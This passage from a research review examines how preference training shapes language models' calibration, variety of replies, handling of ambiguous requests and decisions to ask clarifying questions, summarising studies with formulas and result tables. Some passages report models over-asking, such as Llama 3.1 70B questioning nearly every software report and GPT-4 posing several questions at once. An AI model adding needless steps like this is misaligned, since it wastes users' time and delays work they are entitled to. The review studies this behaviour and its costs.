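To look for a cause, the researchers added random confidence ratings to existing answers and gave them to reward models. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher rating, even if the answer was bad. They also chose the worse of two different answers more often when it had a high rating and the better one had a low rating. Ordinary replies rarely contain numerical ratings, so this is only indirect evidence of how reward models score confident prose.

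One of their remedies changes the reward during PPO:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer without its rating, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the average is 1, a good answer with a reward of 3 receives a final reward of 4.6 at 90% confidence and 1.4 at 10%. A poor answer with a reward of −1 receives −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%.

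Another remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on good answers and low ones on bad answers. With Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, this reduced calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Both remedies rely on human or learned judgments of answer quality, so if a fluent answer to an unanswerable question gets a high reward, training will also reward the model for stating it confidently.

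Reinforcement learning for reasoning can produce overconfidence as well. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics and found that a reward for correctness alone left them overconfident. Such a reward takes no account of the confidence a model states. Models trained with a *Brier* reward, which subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), were well calibrated in most tests. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

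$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The penalty is smallest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For a question with no correct answer, that chance is zero. A model can learn this from the reward only if developers include such questions in training and mark every definite answer as wrong.

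## Do they consider fewer readings of a request?

A fine-tuned model's replies to a repeated question usually resemble each other more than a base model's do. But a single reply from the fine-tuned model often covers more than one from the base model, so similar replies do not prove that it considers fewer readings. Most of the research concerns summaries, creative writing and matters of opinion. The study most relevant to ambiguous questions found that chat models covered more readings per answer than people did, but it did not include base models.

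### Three kinds of variety

"How many universities are there in Cambridge?" could be about Cambridge in England or Cambridge in Massachusetts. Suppose three models each answer it ten times:

| Model | Its ten replies | Readings in one reply | Entropy across replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six about England, four about Massachusetts | 1 | 0.97 bits |
| B | Ten about England | 1 | 0 |
| C | Ten about both, with England first | 2 | 0 |

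*Entropy* measures how hard it is to predict which kind of reply will come next:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of replies of kind $i$. Entropy is zero when all replies are of the same kind, and one bit when they are split evenly between two kinds.

Model A's replies vary the most across samples, but a person who asks it once hears about only one city. Models B and C each give the same kind of reply every time, so both have zero entropy. Model B has dropped a reading, while Model C serves everybody by combining the readings in each reply. A study that measures only how alike the replies are therefore cannot distinguish a model that has lost readings from one that has combined them.

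The default reading is a separate matter again. Model B could switch from England to Massachusetts without any change in the last two columns.

A developer may well want to turn model A into model C. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, answering "probably" every time is more useful than answering "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise.

### The "mode collapse" posts

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted on LessWrong by the researcher janus in November 2022, compared text-davinci-002 with the davinci base model. It used the term *mode collapse* to mean drastic biases towards particular completions.

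When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that the question had no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The reply sounds as inclusive as model C's, but it offers no interpretation of the question, not even that "bugs" might mean software faults.

Janus tried to restore variety by raising the *temperature*, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent. When janus edited a reply partway through, text-davinci-002 would adapt for a sentence or so and then usually return to much the same ending, which janus called an *attractor*.

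The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, shortened the title and put a correction at the top. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported the correction in a separate post. The observations were still valid, but they now suggested that supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs could also narrow the range of a model's responses.

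Arthur Conmy followed up in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) by adding text-davinci-003, which, unlike text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. Conmy also got the davinci base model to repeat a story ending that janus had treated as a symptom of collapse, though at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's replies more alike.

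A serious limitation of the test is that it measured the entropy of only one token, the number itself. One commenter pointed out that a model could vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding. Similarly, a model might phrase its answer about Cambridge in many ways and always refer to the one in England. Conmy agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and added that the GPT-4 report, which came out after the test, did show an RLHF model with lower entropy.

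*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole outputs. It reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently, so measuring only one kind of variety could lead to the wrong conclusion about either stage.

Models trained with RLHF can have attractors, which are outputs they tend to return to. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B each continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat version's texts formed distinct clusters of meaning, while the base version's were more scattered. When Mohammadi altered a text midway, the chat version returned to its usual account. However, the prompt clearly refers to one person, so the experiment shows that the chat version describes her in fewer ways, not that it considers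 fewer readings of a request. The chat version had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the training stages. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They also tested a third method, *best-of-16*, which samples 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This method uses the reward model without changing the language model's weights.

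To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the SFT and RLHF models. They compared the summaries by wording, by meaning (using an embedding model), and by how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, but there was no meaningful difference in how often they contradicted each other.

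They also took one summary for each post and measured how varied the summaries were across posts. The RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone cannot explain the RLHF model's small loss of variety, and something in the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

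The KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting distribution, yet strengthening it lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. Perhaps the training runs did not reach the optimum that the objective defines.

There is less evidence on instruction following, which matters more here. Kirk and colleagues ran initial tests on instruction-following models from another project, AlpacaFarm, and saw no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect their measures missed a difference, because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence, while these models wrote much longer replies and the RLHF version wrote the longest. Another possible reason is that the AlpacaFarm SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF, so any narrowing may have happened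 before the comparison began.

With GPT-4 as judge, the RLHF models also outperformed the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In summarization, both models' performance dropped by about the same amount when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. On instructions that combined several steps in one request, the RLHF model's performance dropped much less than the SFT model's. A model can therefore become less varied but more reliable on requests unlike those it trained on.

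Kirk and colleagues' firm result on variety concerns summaries. A summariser has one text and one task, so there are few readings to lose.

### One answer in place of several

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked what happens to the information a base model spreads over several replies. The two terms in the title come from research on how models represent different views. A model has *distributional pluralism* if its views differ from one sample to the next, as with model A, and *Overton pluralism* if a single reply presents the range of reasonable views, as with model C.

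They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers measured similarity as the share of distinct word stems that two replies have in common, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. These are the results for the controversial questions:

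| Model | Helpfulness | Similarity between replies | Length (Llama 2 base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base, with worked examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 2.6 |

The chat model's replies were about twice as similar to each other as the base model's, and eleven times as long. To find out what the extra length contained, the study used GPT-4 to judge how much of the content of the base model's replies to the same question a chat reply covered, and how helpful those base replies were. Base replies that contained something missing from the chat reply were usually unhelpful. Good base replies mostly repeated what the chat reply already contained.

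GPT-4 also sorted the replies to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no and often switched between the two across samples. The chat model answered "both" much more often and more consistently, a shift from A towards C.

The explanation fits Llama 2 Chat better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5's replies were the most alike of all, but they were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, and GPT-4 rated them much lower for depth (3.08 against 4.48). A short reply has less room for several views, and the published comparison of content does not cover GPT-3.5. The helpfulness rating is also limited, because a judge may mark a reply as unhelpful when it answers a reading that few people would have in mind.

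Preference training may not be necessary for this change. As the table shows, a fixed set of worked examples in the prompt made the Llama 2 base model's replies somewhat more like the chat model's. Lake and colleagues then chose examples for each question and added hints about the content, which got a base model to write replies as similar to the chat model's as two of the chat model's own replies were to each other. They conclude that current fine-tuning selects from what a base model can already do. The chat model had both SFT and RLHF, so the study cannot separate their effects.

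A question about dinosaurs on the Ark is controversial but not ambiguous, because it is one question with disputed answers. Presenting both sides of a controversy is a different skill from noticing that a sentence could be read as two different questions.

### Poorly posed questions on Reddit

Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied poorly posed questions from r/NoStupidQuestions, a section of Reddit where people ask about anything, often clumsily. For example, one person asked, "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" The first person to answer discussed titles and training, and the asker then explained that they wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicine.

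For each of 500 questions, GPT-4o and a Gemma model listed possible readings, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. A third model then checked which of those readings each Reddit comment addressed. The researchers measured how poorly posed a question was by the entropy of its readings, weighted by the comments' upvotes. Entropy was low when most commenters settled on one reading.

Twelve instruction-tuned models answered the same questions in five sentences or fewer. The limit was meant to stop them from covering everything, but a model's answer still addressed 77% of the listed readings on average, compared with 44% for a person's answer. The models ranged only from 75% to 80%, and the smallest, with two billion parameters, addressed nearly as many readings as GPT-4o.

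Several features of the study may exaggerate the gap:

- Models wrote the list of readings, so other models might naturally touch on more of it. When six students who play in quiz competitions listed readings for 30 of the questions, 78% of theirs were already on the models' list. Two annotators judged 76% of a sample of the models' readings to be sound.
- The models saw only the question's title. People on Reddit could also read any text below it, which may have told them which reading to choose.
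- People could see earlier comments too, and had no reason to repeat them.

Still, the result contradicts the simple idea that tuned models have narrowed to a single reading. However, when people largely agreed on what a question meant, the models tended either to settle on a different reading or to stay spread over many. For "Why can't I get drunk?", people mostly assumed the asker was drinking without any effect, while the models talked about the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

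Covering less likely readings does sometimes help. A comment that addressed an unpopular reading was 11% more likely to satisfy the asker on the most poorly posed questions than on the clearest ones. One person who asked about the resting position of the tongue was pleased to learn that it is related to a speaker's native language, a reading that was not on the models' list either.

Srikanth and colleagues suggest that models cover so much because developers train them on human satisfaction with answers. Some preference data does favor broad answers, but this explanation is a guess. They did not test base models, so the breadth could equally come from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning.

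### Why familiar answers win

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real open-ended requests, meaning requests with many acceptable answers. According to The Decoder, individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies converged on the same ideas and sometimes on identical phrases. If the same happens with interpretations of ambiguous requests, asking a second company's chatbot would be a poor way to find interpretations the first one missed. However, open-ended requests are not necessarily ambiguous, since a request for a poem can be clear even though countless poems would satisfy it.

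One explanation for the sameness is that raters systematically prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Verbalized Sampling* and call the preference *typicality bias*. They draw on findings from cognitive psychology and report signs of the bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that annotators tend to favour the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned the annotators' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

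A small calculation shows how much a mild bias could matter. Suppose two replies are equally good, but raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for familiarity, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reply's probability before training. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, with KL coefficient $\beta$, the trained probabilities are then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

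If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 3. When one of two equally good replies is twice as probable as the other before training, the bonus makes raters choose it about 53% of the time instead of 50%, which few people would notice in the data. Yet if the replies start at 60% and 40%, training moves them to 77% and 23%, or to 88% and 12% if $\beta = 0.05$. Without the bonus, they would stay at 60% and 40%.

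The same pressure could favour the common reading of an ambiguous request, because an answer to that reading will look more familiar to raters. This is an extrapolation, since the bias concerns which text raters prefer, not how they interpret requests.

The remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, is to ask for several responses at once, each with its probability. VentureBeat's *Researchers find adding this one simple sentence to prompts makes AI models* gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." The most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but even the most typical reply to a request for five has to contain five jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that creative writing produced this way was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as writing requested directly, with no further training and no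 loss of factual accuracy or safety.

The probabilities may be the less important part of the method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with simply asking for all the answers, using questions that have many correct ones. Giving up to 50 answers, GPT-4o found 89.8% of the correct ones with the simple prompt and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B improved slightly when asked for probabilities, from 88.6% to 89.8%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, GPT-4o found only about 68% with either wording, so their placement mattered far more than the probabilities.

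Either way, the model could still produce the less typical answers when asked for a list. Someone worried about a vague request could similarly ask the model to list what the request might mean before answering it, though none of these experiments tested that.

Some training methods are designed to preserve variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists one that selects good but rare responses for the preference data and another that gives unusual answers more weight in the training objective. Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, depending on the model and dataset, some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

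### Which reading becomes the default

Fine-tuning can quickly change a model's default. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments with cultural values, models given one-sided supervised fine-tuning chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened even when the model had initially leaned the other way. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the new default carried over to answers in the models' own words.

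Dierking and colleagues also tried to control the default directly. A developer specifies how often each view should appear, a language model judges which view each reply expresses, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix of views close to the specified one. In their experiments, this improved reward on one cultural dimension and brought the mix of views on another closer to its target. The questions were about values, so the experiments don't show whether the method works for interpreting ambiguous sentences.

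A default can also depend on incidental wording. In janus's tests, minor changes to the request for a random number usually left text-davinci-002's favourite in place, but a completely different prompt often produced another favourite, usually 97, 33 or 42. text-davinci-002's order of preference seemed unrelated to davinci's, and the strong preference for 97 was missing from text-davinci-003, the next model in the series. These tests concern a choice that the instruction leaves open rather than a reading of the instruction itself.

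This is a practical problem for developers whose software relies on the model to fill in what a prompt leaves out, such as the date format, the level of detail or what to do with an empty field. Suppose a prompt leaves ten such choices open, and each default has a 95% chance of staying the same after the next update, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay the same is only about 60%. If the developer specifies five of them in the prompt and the model follows those instructions reliably, the chance rises to about 77%.

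## Can preference training teach models when to ask?

Preference training can teach a language model to ask more and better clarifying questions if the reward depends on what happens after the user replies. In one experiment, after DPO with such a reward, Llama-2-7B asked for clarification on 56% of test questions, up from 12%. Teaching a model when to ask has proved harder. The same model was barely better than chance at identifying the questions people had marked as ambiguous. Most of the methods also rely on simulated users who always reply, and few researchers have tested the methods on real people.

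### When a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question costs the user time and effort, so it pays only if knowing the reading improves the answer by more than that. Suppose reading $i$ has probability $p_i$, and answer $a$ is worth $u(a,i)$ to a user who meant reading $i$. The gain from learning the reading before answering is

$$G = \sum_i p_i \max_a u(a,i) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\, u(a,i)$$

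The first term is the average value when the model gives the best answer for each reading. The second is the value of the best single answer it can give without knowing which reading is intended. If another turn reduces the value by $c$, the model should ask when $G$ is greater than $c$.

In the Mercury example, a full answer on the subject the user meant is worth 1, and the best immediate answer, a short one covering both subjects, is worth 0.7. Asking is therefore better when $c$ is below 0.3. If 95% of users mean the same subject and the model immediately answers on that subject, its answer is worth 0.95 on average, so asking is better only when $c$ is below 0.05.

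These figures assume that the model answers correctly once the user's meaning is clear. Suppose 60% of users mean one thing and 40% another, and the model gets only half its answers right under either reading. It succeeds 30% of the time if it answers the more common reading without asking, and 50% of the time if it asks first. The gain is 20 percentage points, half of what it would be for a model that always answered correctly.

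*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats the decision in much the same way, but instead of attaching a penalty to asking, it lets a system ask about only a fixed percentage of requests. The system therefore has to rank requests by how much clarification would improve the answer. The paper's example of a request that doesn't need clarification is "She's from Boston", which could in theory mean Boston, Georgia.

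They first measured how much clarification helps, using questions from AmbigQA, the dataset of search-engine questions that Su and Cardie also used. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and the users' replies. When every listed reading of a question counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When each reading was weighted by how many of the original annotators had chosen it, the gain was smaller, from 51.8% to 61.8%, because most annotators had chosen a reading that GPT-3 would have guessed anyway. Even with clarification, GPT-3 got 38% of the answers wrong in this weighted test, because it lacked knowledge that asking the user would not have supplied.

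Zhang and Choi then tried to identify which requests are worth asking about. Their method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and sample ten replies that a user might give. If nearly all the replies mean the same thing, one reading dominates and the model should answer without asking. In tests on GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models, the method scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at identifying requests where clarification would improve the answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly whether it needed a follow-up question scored lower, between 0.37 and 0.55.

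### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Ordinary preference labels miss the gain from a question, because raters choose between replies before the user has responded. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose that raters continue the conversation and judge the final answer. In their experiments they simulated the raters, using factual questions to which human annotators had given different answers. The method has six steps:

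1. Each distinct answer from the annotators stands for one user, who wants that answer.
2. The language model proposes six clarifying questions, and a second version of it gives one direct answer.
3. Another model plays each user and replies to each clarifying question.
4. A further model answers the original question in the light of that reply.
5. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies at once, and it wins any tie.
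6. DPO trains the model on pairs of responses ranked by these scores.

Suppose four people ask "Who won the US Open?" at the end of 2023. Two mean the men's singles in tennis, one means the women's singles and one means the golf tournament. The scores might be:

| First response | Users who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|
| "Novak Djokovic." | 2 of 4 |
| "Which year?" | 2 of 4 |
| "Tennis or golf?" | 3 of 4 |
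| "Which sport, and which event?" | 4 of 4 |

All four users reply "this year" to the second response, so it helps nobody and loses the tie to the direct answer. The tie rule is the method's only penalty for asking, so $c$ in the earlier rule is practically zero. A question that helped one user in a hundred would still beat a direct answer, even if it annoyed the other 99.

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three base models and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 60% of them ambiguous. For comparison, they ran DPO with an ordinary reward model, which other researchers had trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies. The scores below are F1, which rewards a model for giving the answers users wanted and penalises it for giving others.

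| Training | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once, SFT | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with ordinary labels | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| Asks or answers, SFT | 21.3 | 20.3 | 28.2 |
| Asks or answers, DPO with future-turn labels | 24.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |

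Future-turn labels outperformed ordinary ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Ordinary labels helped Llama-2-7B but made little difference to the other two models. Some of the gain from future-turn labels may come from access to correct answers, because those labels drew on the annotators' answers to these kinds of questions and the ordinary reward model did not.

Preference training evidently doesn't have to suppress clarifying questions. Among the models that could choose whether to ask, DPO raised the share of questions on which they asked for clarification from 12% to 56% for Llama-2-7B, from 43% to 61% for Gemma-7B and from 40% to 57% for Llama-3-8B.

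Zhang, Knox and Choi also checked whether Llama-2-7B asked at the right times. Its choices matched the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. A separate copy of the model, trained only to decide when to ask, reached 59.0%. The researchers argue that human labels are the wrong target, since there is no point in asking about an ambiguous question if the model can't use the reply. On a measure that takes this into account, their model scored 61.9% and the separate copy 57.7%. But their model's final answers scored only 0.9 points higher than with random timing, so it had learned to ask questions but not much about when to ask them.

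### Self-training on useful questions

Researchers can check a model's final answer to a factual question against a list of correct answers, but most requests have no such list. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) uses everyday requests such as "What type of wine goes best with steak?", where the best reply depends on the person's tastes and circumstances.

GPT-4 read a request and a description of an invented person, then wrote an ideal reply for that person. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct played the person. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model in training, saw only the request and had to learn about the person by asking questions. Combining requests with invented people gave 25,500 cases.

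For each training case, the researchers generated ten short conversations. They kept the conversation that made GPT-4's ideal reply most probable under the original Mistral model, then fine-tuned Mistral on the questions in it. This favored questions whose answers made the ideal reply easier to predict. After two rounds, Mistral's final replies beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks.

Training a model only on questions can make it worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues therefore included final replies in the training conversations, and the model's answers were worse without them. The researchers, not the model, set the length of these conversations, and they repeated the request to prompt a final reply when measuring how useful the questions were. The experiment therefore shows that the model's questions improved, but not that it could stop asking at the right time.

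STaR-GATE is a form of supervised fine-tuning, because it trains the model to imitate the best conversation and uses no rejected ones. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, argue that this lets the model keep asking irrelevant questions. They add a DPO stage that contrasts the best of the ten conversations with the worst, and report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

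Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put a price on the user's time. To score a reply, they let a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, continue the conversation for a few turns. They then calculated the reward for the conversation as a whole:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the conversation achieved the user's goal, for instance whether the final code passed its tests. The middle term penalizes every token the user reads or writes, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, so it plays the same role as $c$. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A reply's score is the average of $R$ over several possible continuations. A question therefore gets a high score if it leads to a better result or saves the user from reading a long and useless answer.

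The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in four ways with this reward. They also gave the original model a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

| Version | Documents (overlap with the target text) | Code (pass rate) | Maths (accuracy) | Tokens per maths conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 3,400 |
| Original with prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 2,900 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 2,880 |
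| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 2,590 |
| DPO on saved conversations | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 2,400 |
| The same, then DPO on new conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 2,370 |

SFT alone did little better than the prompt. PPO improved on SFT for documents and code but not for maths, and both DPO versions beat SFT on all three tasks. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best alternative, but this is a relative figure. On maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% with the prompt to 16.5%.

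On the documents task, they also compared this reward with rewards for the immediate reply alone, one of which used the same combination of task success, length and engagement. Including future turns gave better documents and shorter conversations, and including more of them generally helped more. This is stronger evidence for future-turn rewards than the comparison by Zhang, Knox and Choi, because the two rewards that used the same combination differed only in how many future turns they included.

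### Rewards for timing

Several methods from 2026 try to reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for how much the user's reply helps the model and another for asking when a request is ambiguous. Models trained with only the first reward asked useful questions but too few of them, while those trained with only the second asked more often but learned less from the replies. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with both reached an F1 score of 0.795 on the PACIFIC dataset. The method needs training requests already labeled for ambiguity.

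*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) produces such labels automatically. Five language models answer the same request, and software groups answers with the same meaning. The more the answers differ, the higher their entropy, and an entropy of 0.45 or more marks the request as unclear. This threshold is very low for five models, because the entropy is already 0.50 when four answers agree and one differs.

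That answer may differ because one model has made a mistake, not because the request is unclear. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request is complete, and a third settle any conflict. The extra checks helped on CLAMBER, a test that covers many kinds of unclear request. A model trained on entropy labels alone made the right decision about whether to ask 48.6% of the time. Training on the full labels raised this to 62.0%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 65.2%. An earlier system, ClariLM, reached 64.2% with about twelve times as many training examples, some of them preference judgments. On a different test, of vague requests for help with tasks, ClariLM scored 89.7% and Yang and colleagues' model scored 87.0%.

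Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models better at judging when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out what a speaker is referring to, and some cases take more than one question. The table shows how often each method asked exactly as many questions as necessary and then answered correctly. GRPO and ArCHer are reinforcement learning methods.

| Questions needed | SFT | GRPO | ArCHer |
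|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 85.9% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| Three | 47.9% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

A method that teaches a model to ask one good question may fail when the user's answer leaves part of the request unclear. Zhang, Knox and Choi's method allows only one question, and CLAIM covers only the model's first reply to a request.

### Telling the model to ask

Prompting takes far fewer resources than new training, and it can increase the number of questions a model asks, as it did for GPT-3.5's follow-ups in emotional support conversations. Shaikh and colleagues call the accompanying gain in agreement with human supporters minimal and conclude that prompting alone will not easily fix the problem. That seems too harsh for follow-ups, where the prompt closed more than half of the gap between GPT-3.5's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. But the prompt did not help GPT-3.5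 judge when to check what someone had meant. Such clarifications rose from none to 1.2% of messages, and their agreement with human ones was slightly worse than chance.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a Microsoft Research study by Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, had more encouraging results, partly because it measured whether users got what they wanted rather than whether the model behaved like a person. The researchers had GPT-4 recommend films to simulated users who had up to four requirements but left some out of their requests, and scored each recommendation by the share of requirements it met.

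In one prompt, Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to check whether it had enough information before replying, which hardly changed its behaviour. In another, they told it to ask about any important factors the user had not mentioned, and otherwise to answer directly. The second prompt led to better recommendations when the request left out most of the requirements, and about equally good ones when the request was complete. However, GPT-4 often responded to the vaguest requests with more than three questions at once, which the researchers describe as irrational for a user to engage with.

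They also tried choosing the instruction to suit the request. For each new request, a program looked up the five most similar earlier ones, checked which kind of response had worked best for them, and told GPT-4 to respond that way. This did slightly better than the fixed prompt.

Models also asked too much in other experiments. Wu and colleagues' prompted model sometimes asked unnecessarily, and in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' tests Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every software report, complete or not. A test that counts only missed questions would reward this habit. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, therefore label each conversation as stopping too early, stopping at the right time or asking too much. Their tasks are business planning problems with missing facts, such as whether a courier has to return to the depot. The simulated user reveals a fact only if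 the model asks for it.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users make these experiments affordable, but Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs always answered, and did so truthfully, while a real person might give up on the conversation. If one in ten users leaves when the model asks which Mercury they mean, asking is worth at most 0.9 and is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.2; if three in ten leave, it is never worthwhile.

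A simulated user may also give away information that a real one doesn't have. In Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments, the simulator saw the answer the user wanted. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Hints might explain why asking helped even on questions with only one correct answer. The future-turn version of Llama-2-7B scored 38.3 on these questions, and the version that answered at once scored 25.4. The researchers suggest instead that clarifying questions help a model find correct answers in general. A test with people who didn't know the answer would show whether hints explain the gain.

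The best evidence from real users comes from Wu and colleagues, who asked 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write documents with an AI assistant. The workers did not know which assistant they had. Those with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This suggests the extra questions were worth answering, at least for people paid to finish a document. CollabLLM also made more suggestions than the other assistants, so questions may account for only part of the benefit.

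Yang and colleagues also had human judges compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models. CLAIM won more comparisons than it lost against most of them, with more ties against the larger models. But the judges only read the questions and didn't have to answer them, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much another turn would burden a user. Repeated questions take time, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that they can also lead people to disclose sensitive information.

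### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to respond to an unclear request with a robust answer or a safe guess where possible, to state their assumptions, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Asking questions was a default in live conversations but not when the output goes straight into another program, which usually cannot reply. OpenAI told agents to be more cautious, since their misunderstandings can do irreversible damage.

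Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It treats waiting for a person during long tasks as a real drawback, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and carrying on in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to reverse. The constitution says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

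Neither company puts numbers on these trade-offs, but the value-of-asking rule leads to the same advice. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which folder the user wants to delete, and deleting the right one scores 1. If deleting the wrong one scores 0, asking is better only when the penalty for asking, $c$, is below 0.05. If deleting the wrong one scores −10, acting at once scores 0.45 on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), so asking is better whenever $c$ is below 0.55.

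## Does the test decide which model looks better?

The test often decides which model looks better. In the Mercury example, a model trained on the outcomes of whole conversations scores slightly worse than the untrained model if raters see only its first reply, but much better if they rate it after the conversation ends. In a real comparison of GPT-4o with a Gemini model, AI judges reversed their verdict on the same answers once they had information about the user.

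### Two meanings of "biased"

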